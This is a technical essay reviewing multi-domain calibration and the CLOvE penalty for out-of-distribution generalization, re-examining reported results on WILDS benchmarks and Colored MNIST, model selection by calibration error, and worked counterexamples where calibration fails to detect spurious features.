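| PovertyMap | IRM | 0.735 (0.117) | 0.812 (0.016) | 0.815 (0.015) | – |
| PovertyMap | DeepCORAL | 0.832 (0.011) | 0.835 (0.009) | 0.837 (0.011) | – |

The average gain from CLOvE is 10.3 points on FMoW, 6.6 on Camelyon17 and 17.7 on CivilComments. (For CivilComments, the text of the paper gives an average improvement of 21.5%, which does not follow from the table. The text also treats these scores as worst-case performance, while a caption calls them average group accuracy.)

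CLOvE's 11.5-point gain over ERM on FMoW is far too large to be chance. With four runs, the standard error of an average is half the standard deviation, so the gain is almost ten times the standard error of the difference. On Camelyon17, the 9.1-point gain over ERM is only 1.2 times the standard error, because the original networks varied so much from seed to seed. The adjustments start from the same trained networks, so the gain in each run would be more informative, but the paper reports only averages.

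The smaller spread may be useful in itself. On Camelyon17, the standard deviation for ERM falls from 14.4 to 4.9 points, which suggests that the adjustment mostly improves the bad runs. Similarly, for IRM on PovertyMap, naive calibration alone raised the correlation from 0.735 to 0.812 and cut its standard deviation from 0.117 to 0.016. The other changes on PovertyMap are at most 0.005, well within the noise.

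Only Camelyon17 and PovertyMap have entirely new test environments. FMoW's test data covers the same five regions as its training data, but in different years. CivilComments has the same eight groups in training and test, so its results are more about fairness between known groups than generalization to an unknown one.

### What a moved threshold can do

In a task with two classes, isotonic regression changes decisions almost entirely by moving the cut-off, so it cannot make a network ignore a feature. Yet on Camelyon17, naive calibration alone achieves half of CLOvE's improvement to ERM (4.6 of 9.1 points) and most of its improvement to IRM (2.4 of 3.1). On CivilComments, naive calibration achieves 80% of CLOvE's improvement to ERM and improves IRM slightly more than CLOvE does, but IRM's original score of 40.61% was worse than guessing.

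A small correction to a network's calibration can raise its accuracy much more in a new hospital than in the training hospitals. Suppose that the network's raw scores follow bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred on 2 for ill patients and on −2 for healthy ones, and that both groups are equally large. The best cut-off is 0, but the network is slightly miscalibrated and uses 0.5. Moving the cut-off to 0 raises accuracy in the training hospitals from 96.3% to 97.7%. Now suppose that a new hospital stains its tissue differently, which lowers every score by 2. The same correction raises accuracy there from 65.4% to 75.0%, although it changes neither the network's dependence on the stain nor its AUC in any of the hospitals.

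In this example the correction happens to move the cut-off in the right direction. If the stain had raised every score by 2, moving the cut-off down would have reduced accuracy in the new hospital from 84.6% to 75.0%. The experiments on Camelyon17 have only one test hospital, so they don't show how often a correction learned from other hospitals is in the right direction.

The results differ on FMoW, where naive calibration adds less than half a point, robust calibration adds 2 to 5, and CLOvE adds 8 to 12. Robust calibration must have treated the classes differently, because applying one non-decreasing function to all 62 probabilities would leave the most likely class the same. However, Wald and colleagues describe the method only for two classes. Robust calibration also minimizes the error in the worst environment, and FMoW is scored on its worst region, so we would expect some gain even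 if no spurious feature is involved.

### Extra labelled data

All three adjustments need labelled data from several environments. The original networks don't seem to have been trained on these data, though a fair baseline would have used them too. For Camelyon17, the data are the 60,000 held-out images mentioned earlier, 15,000 from each of the four training hospitals.

The image counts also raise a doubt about the split. The 335,996 training images, 60,000 held-out images and 85,054 test images add up to 481,050, but Wald and colleagues put the whole collection at 450,000. Either some images appear in two sets or one of the counts is wrong. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, 2022) gives the counts for the standard WILDS split, in which three hospitals supply 302,436 training images and 33,560 held-out images. Together these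 make 335,996, the same as the training count above.

If these are the same images, the original networks trained on data from three hospitals, and only the adjustments used labels from the fourth. The networks would already have trained on the other 45,000 calibration images. This is a guess based on arithmetic, and a mistake in the reported numbers could also explain the match. The possibility matters because data from an additional hospital should help with predictions at a new one, with or without a calibration penalty.

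Wald and colleagues don't say which of FMoW's two sets of held-out images they used. One has 11,483 images from the training years, 2002 to 2013, and the other has 19,915 from 2013 to 2016. The test images date from 2016 to 2018, so with the later set the adjusted models would have learned from labels much closer in time to the test. It is also unclear which set they used for PovertyMap, which has 1,000 held-out images from the 13 training countries and 4,000 from five other countries.

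Access to more data can't fully explain CLOvE's advantage, because the three adjustments apparently used the same data and CLOvE still beat robust calibration by 7 points on average on FMoW. But a new network with three hidden layers can learn far more from 10,000 or 20,000 images than a monotone function can. The experiments lack a control that trains the same new layers on the same held-out images with $\lambda = 0$, which would remove only the penalty. Without that control, they cannot separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of retraining the top of the network on new data.

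### An independent test on lymph node images

Zhang and colleagues tested CLOvE on Camelyon17 under stricter conditions. They used the standard split, the same type of network and five random seeds, and applied the penalty during ordinary training, so ERM and CLOvE learned from the same images. They chose settings such as the penalty weight in two ways, either by accuracy on held-out images from the three training hospitals or by accuracy in a fourth hospital, and tested the models on a fifth.

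With the first way of choosing, CLOvE reached 71.7% on average and ERM 66.6%. With the second, CLOvE reached 69.0% and ERM 70.2%. The standard deviations range from 8.7 to 12.1 points, and Zhang and colleagues consider none of these differences significant. Test accuracy also varied erratically with the penalty weight.

They then froze all but the top layer of the ERM-trained network and retrained only that layer. This is relevant to a suggestion by Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, in a later paper than the one discussed above, that ERM may already learn all the features needed for new environments. If so, a better top layer should be enough, but it wasn't in this experiment. CLOvE, IRMv1 and V-REx (a method that penalizes differences in loss between environments) all reached 69.6%, with the same standard deviation of 10.5, when the team chose settings on the training hospitals. Three different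 penalties rarely give identical results unless they have almost no effect, and choosing settings by accuracy in the training hospitals tends to favour the weakest penalty.

Better features made a much larger difference. Zhang and colleagues propose a procedure, nicknamed Bonsai, that builds them as follows.

1. Train a network with ERM and divide the training images into those it classifies correctly and those it gets wrong.
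2. Train a second network from scratch to keep the loss low in whichever of the two groups is worse. Features that served the first network well are of little use for the images it got wrong, so the second network has to find others.
3. Train one further network to reproduce the predictions of both. Its internal features then have to cover what each of the two had found.
4. Freeze those features and train only a top layer, with or without a penalty.

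The table compares the results on the unseen hospital, in percent, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Features | Method | Settings chosen on training hospitals | Settings chosen on a fourth hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| From ERM, trainable | ERM | 66.6 (9.8) | 70.2 (8.7) |
| From ERM, trainable | IRMv1 | 68.6 (6.8) | 68.5 (6.2) |
| From ERM, trainable | CLOvE | 71.7 (10.2) | 69.0 (12.1) |
| From ERM, frozen | CLOvE | 69.6 (10.5) | 69.2 (9.5) |
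| From Bonsai, frozen | ERM | 78.2 (2.6) | 78.6 (2.6) |
| From Bonsai, frozen | IRMv1 | 78.0 (2.1) | 79.1 (2.1) |
| From Bonsai, frozen | CLOvE | 77.8 (2.2) | 78.6 (2.6) |

Once the network had the richer features, plain ERM did as well as CLOvE, so the penalty gave no further benefit, at least on this task. The second network alone reached 73.2%, so much of ERM's shortfall evidently came from features it had never learned, which a penalty on the top layers can't supply. Another round, which added a third network, reduced accuracy with frozen features to about 73%.

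This doesn't refute the result of Wald and colleagues, because the two teams used CLOvE differently. Zhang and colleagues applied the penalty to the training images, on which a network that has memorized its data looks calibrated anyway. Small batches also make the penalty noisy, and theirs contained only 32 images, or about 11 per hospital if the three hospitals contributed equally. A test of the original method, with held-out data and the control described above, would give stronger evidence.

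### Coloured digits

Colored MNIST avoids most of these complications because we know which feature is spurious. Wald and colleagues trained 100 small networks with each of ERM, IRMv1 and CLOvE, and chose the settings at random.

They first reproduced the failure of IRMv1 that Kamath and colleagues had predicted, with the roles of the features reversed. Colour is now stable, with 5% noise everywhere, while the digit is wrong 10% of the time in one training environment, 20% in the other and 90% at test. Most CLOvE networks had a test loss close to that of the best invariant predictor. To compare the methods without using test data, they picked the network with the lowest training objective at $\lambda = 10^6$ for each method. The CLOvE network was very close to the best invariant predictor, while the IRMv1 network had a test loss close to that of the flawed predictor that passes the gradient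 test and still uses the spurious feature. The theoretical difference between a single calibration test and all of them therefore also appears in trained networks.

CLOvE did less well when the digit was the stable feature and had 5% label noise. The networks misread digits about as often as the noise flipped the labels, and Wald and colleagues found it difficult to reach the exact invariant classifier. At the original noise levels, both methods produced some networks close to the best invariant one, but IRMv1 produced more of them. The team attributes the difference to settings it had not tuned for CLOvE.

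The independent results agree with that last finding. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on the original Colored MNIST with nine methods, among them CLOvE, IRMv1, V-REx and Fishr, which penalizes differences between environments in the variance of the loss gradients. They used an "oracle" as an upper limit. This was the same kind of network trained on images without the spurious colour, and it reached 72.1% accuracy. The table gives test accuracy in percent for some of the methods.

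| Method | Random start | Start from an ERM network | Frozen Bonsai features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOvE | 43.9 (4.2) | 63.7 (2.5) | 68.4 (0.8) |
| IRMv1 | 54.0 (2.4) | 68.9 (1.1) | 69.9 (0.6) |
| V-REx | 53.1 (2.0) | 69.3 (0.7) | 69.9 (0.4) |
| Fishr | 53.9 (1.5) | 69.2 (0.9) | 69.4 (0.8) |
| ERM | 27.3 (0.4) | 27.3 (0.4) | 35.6 (1.2) |

In every column, CLOvE is far better than ERM but the weakest of the four penalties. These numbers are also inflated, because Zhang and colleagues selected the settings by test accuracy, which they admit is hard to avoid on such a small data set. For CLOvE with an ERM start, they chose the best of five penalty weights, five lengths of pretraining and 25 stopping points. Someone applying these methods to a real problem would have no test labels from the new environment, so they could not choose settings this way.

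In a variant with different noise levels, where the digit predicts the label better than colour does, CLOvE barely outperformed ERM on frozen Bonsai features, scoring 71.9% against 71.7%. The other five penalties scored between 78.5% and 84.0%. The hyperparameter search may explain the gap, since Zhang and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 100 for CLOvE on this variant, but from 1,000 to 100,000 for IRMv1, V-REx and Fishr.

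### Why the penalties are hard to train

None of the nine methods worked from a random start at any of the five penalty weights. Zhang and colleagues explain this by plotting three of the penalties, including IRMv1, for a version of the two-feature example. All three are low when the network's outputs are close to zero, which corresponds to predicted probabilities near 50%, and a randomly initialized network starts there. The constant predictor satisfies the constraint, so a strong penalty keeps the network near it.

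CLOvE has the same problem, as a rough calculation shows. Take the original noise levels and predictors that use only the digit, with an output of $0.5 + s$ when the digit indicates 1 and $0.5 - s$ when it indicates 0. At $s = 0$ this is the constant predictor and at $s = 0.25$ it is the digit rule, and both are calibrated. In between, the predictor is underconfident by $0.25 - s$. With the penalty written in terms of the label, as in the formula given earlier, its value in each environment is

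$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.25 - s)^2\,\bigl(1 - k(0.5+s,\ 0.5-s)\bigr).$$

Zhang and colleagues used the kernel $k(r,r') = \exp(-|r-r'|/0.4)$, for which the penalty peaks at about 0.0048 when $s$ is near 0.07. With a weight of 1,000, the lowest they tried on the original task, this peak adds 4.8 to the objective, while moving from the constant to the digit rule reduces the log loss by only 0.13. Gradient descent moves downhill, so it does not push a network that starts near the constant over this ridge, even though the digit rule is better.

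The usual remedy is to begin with ERM and turn on the penalty later. By then the network has useful features and confident outputs, and is far from the constant predictor. But the result depends heavily on when the switch happens. Zhang and colleagues trained with ERM for between 50 and 250 passes through the data before the switch. Too many passes could lower test accuracy by more than 20 points, and no single number suited every method.

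In *Fishr*, Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022) kept the penalty low on Colored MNIST until epoch 190 and then raised it sharply, a timing that IRM's developers had found by grid search. With this schedule, IRM reached a test accuracy of 65.6% and V-REx 67.2%. Their own method, Fishr, reached 71.2% when applied to all the network's weights. A grid search needs a measure of success, and on a real task the only data available for computing one come from the training environments.

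The penalties are also too weak to keep a network at the right answer once it has found it. Zhang and colleagues started six methods, including CLOvE, from a network trained on images without the spurious colour. They then continued training on the coloured images with the largest penalty weight in their range. Test accuracy drifted from its starting value as the networks began to use colour. For IRMv1, one possible reason is that the penalty permits solutions that use colour. For CLOvE, a more likely reason is that its squared penalty is flat near zero, as mentioned earlier.

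Increasing the weight would counter this drift but also raise the ridge around the constant predictor, which is the dilemma in the paper's title. This dilemma may partly explain why Wald and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning, where the lower layers stay fixed and can't drift towards the spurious feature. Freezing the Bonsai features also raised CLOvE's accuracy on Colored MNIST from 67.1% to 68.4% and reduced the standard deviation from 3.8 to 0.8.

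### Unfamiliar images and changed correlations

Results for IRM, the method most closely related to CLOvE, suggest that success on coloured digits is weak evidence of success on photographs. Ramé and colleagues compared 18 methods, though not CLOvE, on DomainBed, a benchmark that gives every method the same limited number of attempts to find good settings. On its version of Colored MNIST, IRM reached 67.7% accuracy and ERM 57.8%. IRM did worse than ERM on all five collections of real images, averaging 60.6% against 65.0%. Both sets of scores use settings chosen on data from the test environment, so poor settings are unlikely to be the main reason IRM did worse on real images.

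The real collections differ from Colored MNIST in what changes at test time. In Colored MNIST, the test images look like the training images, and only the correlation between colour and label changes. In PACS, a model trains on photographs, paintings and cartoons and then has to recognize sketches. Ramé and colleagues call the first a correlation shift and the second a diversity shift. Calibration in every training environment is a way to detect correlations that change, so there is little reason to expect it to help with a sketch that only looks unfamiliar. Camelyon17 probably involves both shifts, since hospitals differ in how their slides look and in correlations that a network might exploit as shortcuts.

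*Context is Environment* (2023) concludes that no proposed method convincingly beats ERM across the standard benchmarks. Ramé and colleagues claim Fishr is an exception, but it beat ERM by only 0.2 to 1.8 points on the five real datasets. CLOvE's average gains of 7 to 18 points would be extraordinary if the penalty alone had produced them. It seems more likely that the additional labels and retrained layers produced much of the improvement.

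## Can calibration on the training environments show which trained model will generalize?

A calibration measure can also help choose a model after training. Training networks with different random seeds, penalty weights and stopping points produces many candidates, and researchers have to pick one without labels from the new environment. Wald and colleagues suggest picking by calibration in the training environments. This takes little compute and avoids the optimization problem described above, because it doesn't involve training a network on the gradient of the calibration error.

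### Why validation accuracy picks the wrong model

The usual habit is to keep the candidate with the highest accuracy on held-out data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argued that a method for new environments is incomplete until its developers say how to choose among the models it produces. Their benchmark, DomainBed, compares fourteen algorithms under three selection criteria:

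- accuracy on held-out data from the training environments;
- leave-one-out accuracy, where one trains on all environments but one, scores the model on the one left out, and repeats this for each environment;
- accuracy on data from the test environment, known as the "oracle".

Under equal conditions, none of the algorithms beat ERM by more than one percentage point.

Nobody can use the oracle in practice. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) adds that it also makes comparisons unfair, because methods with more settings have more freedom to fit the test data.

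The other two criteria fail on the two-feature example with the original noise levels. In training, a rule that follows the colour is right 85% of the time and the digit rule 75%, so validation accuracy favours the colour rule. Leaving one environment out doesn't help, because the colour rule scores 90% and 80% on the two training environments and the digit rule scores 75% on each. The colour rule does worse than the digit rule only in the test environment, where its accuracy falls to 10%.

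The selection criterion can also change which method scores higher on photographs. TerraIncognita contains camera-trap pictures of wild animals from four locations. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* reports an average accuracy on this dataset of 47.9% for IRM and 47.2% for ERM when models are selected by validation accuracy. With leave-one-out selection, IRM drops to 44.0% and ERM to 46.3%.

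Validation accuracy is sometimes a useful guide. Yoshida and Naganuma (2024), in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, trained ERM and five relatives of IRM on four image collections. For every method, higher training accuracy went with lower test accuracy on Colored MNIST, but the two rose together on rotated digits, PACS and VLCS. The failure thus seems specific to correlation shifts. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) gives the same explanation. It reports that checkpoints with high validation accuracy often do poorly at test, probably because the validation data contain the same spurious correlation as the training data. Someone with only training environments can't be sure which kind of shift the test data will have. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) keeps validation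 accuracy as its criterion to avoid leaking test data, but expresses doubt that it is the best one.

### The lowest calibration error above an accuracy floor

The selection rule of Wald and colleagues has three steps.

1. Recalibrate each candidate with a function of its outputs.
2. Discard every candidate whose validation accuracy in the training environments is below a floor that the user sets.
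3. Measure the ECE of the remaining candidates in each training environment separately, and take the one with the lowest average.

Wald and colleagues call the first step crucial, and the two-feature example shows why. The overconfident version of the digit rule has an ECE of 0.15 in every environment, while ERM's predictor has an ECE of only about 0.04 in each training environment, so without recalibration ERM's predictor would be selected. A single correction reduces the digit rule's ECE to zero but, as shown earlier, cannot do the same for ERM's predictor. The correction has to be the same in every environment, because fitting a separate one in each would make almost any candidate look calibrated, and ECE could no longer distinguish between them.

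Across the networks trained on Colored MNIST, average ECE had a correlation of −0.92 with OOD accuracy, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty. In a straight-line fit, ECE accounts for about 85% of the variation in OOD accuracy and the penalty for about 35%. With the floor at 75%, the rule selected a network with an OOD accuracy of 64.98%. The network with the best validation accuracy reached 10.96%, almost exactly what colour alone would give.

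A later experiment also casts doubt on the IRMv1 penalty as a guide to generalization. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) compares IRMv1 on Colored MNIST with two modified versions that give extra weight to differences between environments. Over the last 50 epochs, ordinary IRMv1's penalty on the training environments was close to zero. The modified versions had larger penalties but higher test accuracy (68.1% and 66.8%, against 64.7%). Once training has minimized a quantity, that quantity is a poor guide to which network is best. The same concern would apply to ECE among networks trained with CLOvE, at least when ECE is measured on the training images.

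### How much depends on the floor

Without a floor, the rule could pick a network that outputs 0.5 for every image. If the floor is too high, it excludes the networks one wants. The two-feature example lets us calculate how quickly this happens. Take a rule that follows the colour in a fraction $q$ of the cases where digit and colour disagree, and the digit in the rest. Its accuracy is

$$0.75 + 0.10\,q \ \text{ in training}, \qquad 0.75 - 0.65\,q \ \text{ at test}.$$

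Each percentage point of training accuracy above 75% therefore lowers test accuracy by 6.5 points. In this range, no other rule based on the two features can have higher test accuracy at the same training accuracy.

| Floor on training accuracy | Highest possible test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 75% | 75% |
| 76.5% | 65% |
| 80% | 42.5% |
| 84% | 16.5% |
| 85% | 10% |

Raising the floor on training accuracy from 75% to 80% leaves only models that do worse than guessing out of domain. Even 75% is probably a little high for real networks. The greyscale network of Arjovsky and colleagues, which had no colour information, reached 73.5% in training and would have missed that floor. The high floor may partly explain why the selected network stayed at 65%.

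The 75% floor also equals the accuracy of a model that reads every digit correctly, which is known here only because the label noise is part of the design. A hospital wouldn't know the equivalent number for its own data. It could repeat the selection with several floors and check whether the choice of model changes, but if it does, the hospital can't tell from the calibration data which floor is right.

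Sample size is a second practical limit, because the choice between models depends on small differences in ECE. In the example, ECE ranges from 0 for the digit rule to 0.05 for the colour rule. With 20,000 held-out cases per environment, split equally among ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured ECE of about 0.007 by chance. With 200 cases per environment, the measured ECE would be about 0.07, which is larger than the difference between the two rules.

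Wald and colleagues also plot calibration against OOD accuracy for their Camelyon17 networks, and the better-calibrated ones tend to be more accurate in the unseen hospital. This is encouraging because the images are real, but the plot is weaker evidence than its number of points suggests. It covers only one test hospital, and anything that helps there, such as a lower decision threshold, helps many of the networks at once.

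### A simulation with 400 networks per data set

*Evaluating the Performance of the Model Selection with Average ECE* (Liu, 2022), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested the idea on synthetic data in which the label causes all the features. Some features have the same distribution given the label in every environment, while the spurious ones are Gaussian with a random mean and covariance in each environment, much as in the first theorem of Wald and colleagues. On each of three data sets, Liu trained 400 small neural networks with identical settings, so they differed only because of randomness in training. The table shows how two possible selection criteria correlate with OOD accuracy.

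| Data set | Training environments | Unseen environments | Spurious features | Stable features | Average ECE | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 8 | 4 | 4 | −0.84 | 0.37 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 5 | 5 | −0.64 | 0.37 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 7 | 7 | −0.70 | 0.31 |

ECE was the better predictor on all three, even after Liu adjusted for validation accuracy, with correlations of −0.82, −0.56 and −0.71. The thesis doesn't mention recalibrating the networks first, so the full rule might do even better.

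These data suit the method because each set has at least two more training environments than spurious features. By the count of unknowns given earlier, that should normally be enough to expose a spurious feature. Validation accuracy also correlated positively with OOD accuracy, so the simulation doesn't cover cases where choosing by accuracy seriously harms OOD performance. Liu reports correlations over all 400 networks, not the OOD accuracy of the network each criterion would pick, and a criterion can separate good networks from bad ones without helping to choose among the best ten.

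Liu also tested naive calibration with seven kinds of classifier on 200 data sets. Each set had four training and four unseen environments, with 6,000 cases per environment. Average OOD accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points for logistic regression, 2.1 for a linear support vector machine, 1.5 for a neural network and 0.5 for AdaBoost. The changes for decision trees, random forests and naive Bayes were between 0.1 and 1.0 points and could be due to chance. Liu concludes that naive calibration at least does no harm, but this is true only on average, because moving the threshold can lower accuracy on a single data set.

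In the thesis, the AUC rose slightly more than the accuracy for three of the four classifiers that clearly improved, for example by 0.038 against 0.032 for logistic regression. This is odd because isotonic regression keeps the patients in the same order, apart from ties, so it should hardly change the AUC. Perhaps Liu computed the AUC from the yes-or-no predictions instead of the probabilities, which would make it almost the same as accuracy. Or the software may have refitted the classifiers while calibrating them.

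In a third experiment, Liu added training environments one at a time, up to ten. The number of environments correlated with OOD accuracy at 0.85 or higher for six of the seven classifiers, and at 0.37 for AdaBoost. When Liu instead added the same amount of data from the first environment, OOD accuracy fell steadily for logistic regression (correlation −0.94) and the neural network (−0.88). The extra data from one hospital presumably made these two models rely more on that hospital's spurious features.

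### Does an equal ECE in every environment mean invariance?

Yoshida and Naganuma use ECE differently. They ask how much it varies between environments, and treat a small variance as a sign that a model is invariant. Besides ERM and IRMv1, they compare four variants:

- IB-IRM adds a penalty on the variance of the network's features, which is meant to squeeze out unnecessary information (an "information bottleneck").
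- BIRM averages the IRMv1 penalty over random changes to the parameters, so that it fits the training data less closely.
- IRM Game trains one classifier per environment and predicts with their average.
- PAIR looks for a compromise between the losses of ERM, IRMv1 and V-REx.

The table gives their results on Rotated MNIST (digits turned by 15 to 75 degrees in training and upright in testing), PACS and VLCS. Accuracy and test ECE are percentages averaged over the three collections. The variances are in squared percentage points, so a variance of 25 means ECE typically differs from its average by about 5 points.

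| Method | Test accuracy | Test ECE | ECE variance, Rotated MNIST | ECE variance, PACS | ECE variance, VLCS | Average variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.4 | 10.20 | 2.21 | 19.86 | 17.97 | 13.35 |
| IRMv1 | 78.1 | 13.83 | 3.61 | 23.62 | 65.99 | 31.07 |
| IB-IRM | 76.8 | 7.45 | 0.17 | 22.10 | 5.80 | 9.36 |
| BIRM | 75.0 | 11.00 | 1.85 | 45.78 | 12.84 | 20.16 |
| IRM Game | 76.7 | 9.22 | 4.37 | 16.73 | 6.49 | 9.20 |
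| PAIR | 75.5 | 11.45 | 11.17 | 6.19 | 33.50 | 16.95 |

Yoshida and Naganuma conclude that IB-IRM is the most consistent. It has the lowest variance on two of the three collections and the lowest average test ECE, but on PACS it does worse than ERM. IRM Game has a slightly lower average variance (printed as 9.22, though the three values average 9.20), so the caption is wrong to describe IB-IRM's as the lowest. These two averages are indistinguishable, because each method has three seeds and standard deviations reach 20 on single collections.

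IRMv1 has by far the largest variance and also the highest accuracy, so the comparison can't show that a small variance leads to good predictions. It also doesn't prove that the variance is a bad guide to accuracy, because Yoshida and Naganuma stopped training early, at a point chosen to make the methods' test accuracies as similar as possible.

On Colored MNIST, IRMv1, IB-IRM, BIRM and PAIR each had similar calibration errors in training and at test, while ERM's error was much larger at test. A stronger bottleneck improved accuracy and ECE in the test environment. The team chose these models by test accuracy, so a user without test labels could not expect to find models this good.

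The step from invariance to equal ECE is the weak point of the argument. Invariance requires each bin of outputs to have the same label rate in every environment. If each bin's average output is also the same across environments, so is the gap between confidence and accuracy. Yoshida and Naganuma assume that networks are overconfident in every bin, drop the sign of the gap, and conclude that the ECEs are equal.

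The two hospitals from the start are a counterexample to this argument. The model has an ECE of 0.05 in both, but it is overconfident in one and underconfident in the other. The variance in ECE is therefore zero even though the model is not invariant.

ERM's predictor in the two-feature example also has the same ECE, 0.0427, in both training environments. This happens whenever a model is calibrated on the pooled data from two equally large environments. Its errors at each output cancel between the environments, so they are equal in absolute size and the two ECEs are identical, however far apart the label rates are. After a pooled recalibration, the variance of the ECE across two such environments would therefore be close to zero for nearly every candidate. The average ECE used by Wald and colleagues doesn't have this problem, because it is zero only if the ECE is zero in each environment.

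Even if a model is overconfident in every environment, equal ECEs don't show that its outputs correspond to the same risks in each. Suppose a model outputs 0.7 for half the patients in each of two hospitals and 0.9 for the other half. The true rates are 0.65 and 0.75 in the first hospital and 0.55 and 0.85 in the second. The model is overconfident at both outputs in both hospitals and has an ECE of 0.10 in each, but the risk at each output differs between them.

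An invariant model can also have unequal ECEs. Suppose an output of 0.9 means a 70% risk in both hospitals and an output of 0.6 means a 60% risk, so the model is invariant. If the model outputs 0.9 for 80% of patients in one hospital and 20% in the other, and 0.6 for the rest, the ECEs are 0.16 and 0.04. Comparing the label rates bin by bin would test invariance more directly.

Yoshida and Naganuma reply in part to this objection by observing that, in their experiments, models with similar ECEs in training and at test mostly had low ECEs in both. That is reassuring about their particular networks, but two ECEs near zero are bound to be similar, so the useful information in such cases is that the ECEs are low. The variance they compute also includes the ECE in the test environment. It can therefore detect a model like ERM's predictor, whose ECE jumps to about 0.64 there, but it can only be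 used to examine a model after testing, not to choose one beforehand.

Even ECE measured in the test environment doesn't always rank models by accuracy. Yoshida and Slavakis tested several methods on a version of Colored MNIST with pictures of clothing instead of digits. ERM had the lowest accuracy (28.4%) and the highest ECE (54.4%). But of two IRM variants, BIRM was more accurate than BLOC-IRM (75.5% versus 67.3%) despite having a higher ECE (19.6% versus 10.4%). Those figures are for unadjusted outputs, and a single correction might remove BIRM's larger calibration error.

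## When does calibration in every training environment fail to protect a model?

Wald and colleagues, who proposed multi-domain calibration, write that failure cases plausibly exist but do not identify them. Calibration can fail to protect a model when there are too few training environments or when optimization is poor. A model can also be almost perfectly calibrated in every training environment and still depend on spurious features. Sometimes a model that depends on no spurious features fails the calibration requirement.

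### Inputs that reveal the environment

Suppose technicians in two hospitals put a tag on some X-rays. In hospital A, 90% of the patients with a tag are ill, and in hospital B 80%. A model that sees only the tag has to give all these patients the same probability, so a calibration check in each hospital will show that it is miscalibrated in at least one. But if the model can also recognize the hospital, perhaps from the look of the film, it can output 0.9 for a tag in hospital A and 0.8 in hospital B. It is then calibrated in both hospitals even though it relies on the tag.

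This model also counts as invariant, because Wald and colleagues compare label rates only at output values that occur in both environments, and neither 0.9 nor 0.8 does. Any model that can identify the hospital from its inputs can be invariant in this empty sense. For example, it could round its outputs to three decimals and then add 0.0001 in hospital B.

The problem is general. Suppose each input can occur in only one environment. The best predictor on the pooled data outputs the label rate at each input, $f^*(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$, and this is also the rate in the environment that the input comes from. Averaging over all the inputs in environment $e$ that receive output $p$ gives

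$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f^*(X) = p,\ E = e] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]\ \big|\ f^*(X) = p,\ E = e\,\bigr] = p.$$

The best predictor is therefore already calibrated in every training environment without dropping any features. Choosing the most accurate predictor among those calibrated in every environment then gives the same solution as ordinary training.

In the two-feature example, suppose we add a white border to every image from the environment where colour is 90% reliable. The best predictor then outputs that environment's true rates for images with a border and the other environment's for images without one. It is exactly calibrated in both environments, so its ECE, IRMv1 penalty and CLOvE penalty are all zero. With labels 0 and 1, its squared error is 0.106, compared with 0.109 for ERM's predictor without the border and 0.1875 for the digit rule. But it always predicts the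 label that the colour indicates, so its accuracy in the test environment is 10%, with or without a border.

Chest X-rays are close to this situation because a network can identify the hospital from the image almost without error, as Zech and colleagues found. The problem doesn't arise in the linear-Gaussian theorem because a linear score of Gaussian features can take any value in any environment, so outputs from different environments always overlap.

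Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, prove a more general version of this result for groups of people, which play the role of environments. They compare a model $f$ with the best predictor that also knows the group, $f^B(x,e) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X=x, E=e]$. Let $L(f)$ be the average squared error of $f$ and $L^*$ that of $f^B$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\,f(X) - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X), E]\,\bigr| \;\le\; 4\sqrt{L(f) - L^*}.$$

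The left side is the average calibration error within groups. The excess error $L(f) - L^*$ is the average squared distance between $f$ and $f^B$. The calibration error is the distance between $f$ and the average of $f^B$ over cases with the same output and group, and averaging cannot increase that distance. For squared error, this argument gives the bound without the factor of 4. In the original two-feature example, ERM's predictor has an excess error of 0.0029, whose square root is 0.053, and a calibration error of 0.043.

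The excess error has three possible sources: the input does not fully reveal the group, the type of model is too simple, or there are too few data. If an X-ray reveals its hospital, the first source disappears, and a large network trained on plenty of data has little error from the other two. Such a network will be nearly calibrated in every training hospital without a calibration penalty. The guarantee is weaker for small groups, because the bound for a single group also divides by the square root of its share of the data. Liu and colleagues report that ordinary training came fairly close to calibration for many groupings at once on the UCI Adult data set and on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida.

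This is good for fairness between known groups, but it makes a low calibration error in the training hospitals ambiguous as evidence about a new hospital. The network may have ignored the spurious features, or it may have learned what they mean in each training hospital.

Leaving out a whole hospital helps to tell these apart. If we train only on the environment where colour is 90% reliable, the best predictor is calibrated there but has an ECE of about 0.09 in the other environment, provided it ignores the missing border. The digit rule has an ECE of zero in both. Leave-one-out accuracy was higher for the colour rule in this example, so leave-one-out calibration is the better check.

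Another reply is to require the outputs to have the same distribution in every environment, so they must overlap. In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu and colleagues point out that this is the fairness criterion called demographic parity. It conflicts with calibration whenever the illness is more common in one hospital than in another, because a calibrated model's average output at each hospital equals the share of patients there who are ill.

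### Different base rates

Suppose a shadow appears on the X-rays of 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, in every hospital. The shadow is then nine times as likely in an ill patient as in a healthy one. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{odds of illness given a shadow} = 9 \times \text{odds of illness in the hospital}.$$

A shadow multiplies the odds of illness by nine, and its absence divides them by nine. In a hospital where 50% of patients are ill, the chance of illness is 90% with a shadow and 10% without one. Where only 10% are ill, the chances are 50% and 1.2%. No predictor based on the shadow alone can be calibrated in both hospitals, but a model that also recognizes the hospital can be. Requiring calibration in both therefore excludes the stable rule while still allowing a model that depends on the hospital, which is the kind of model the requirement should detect.

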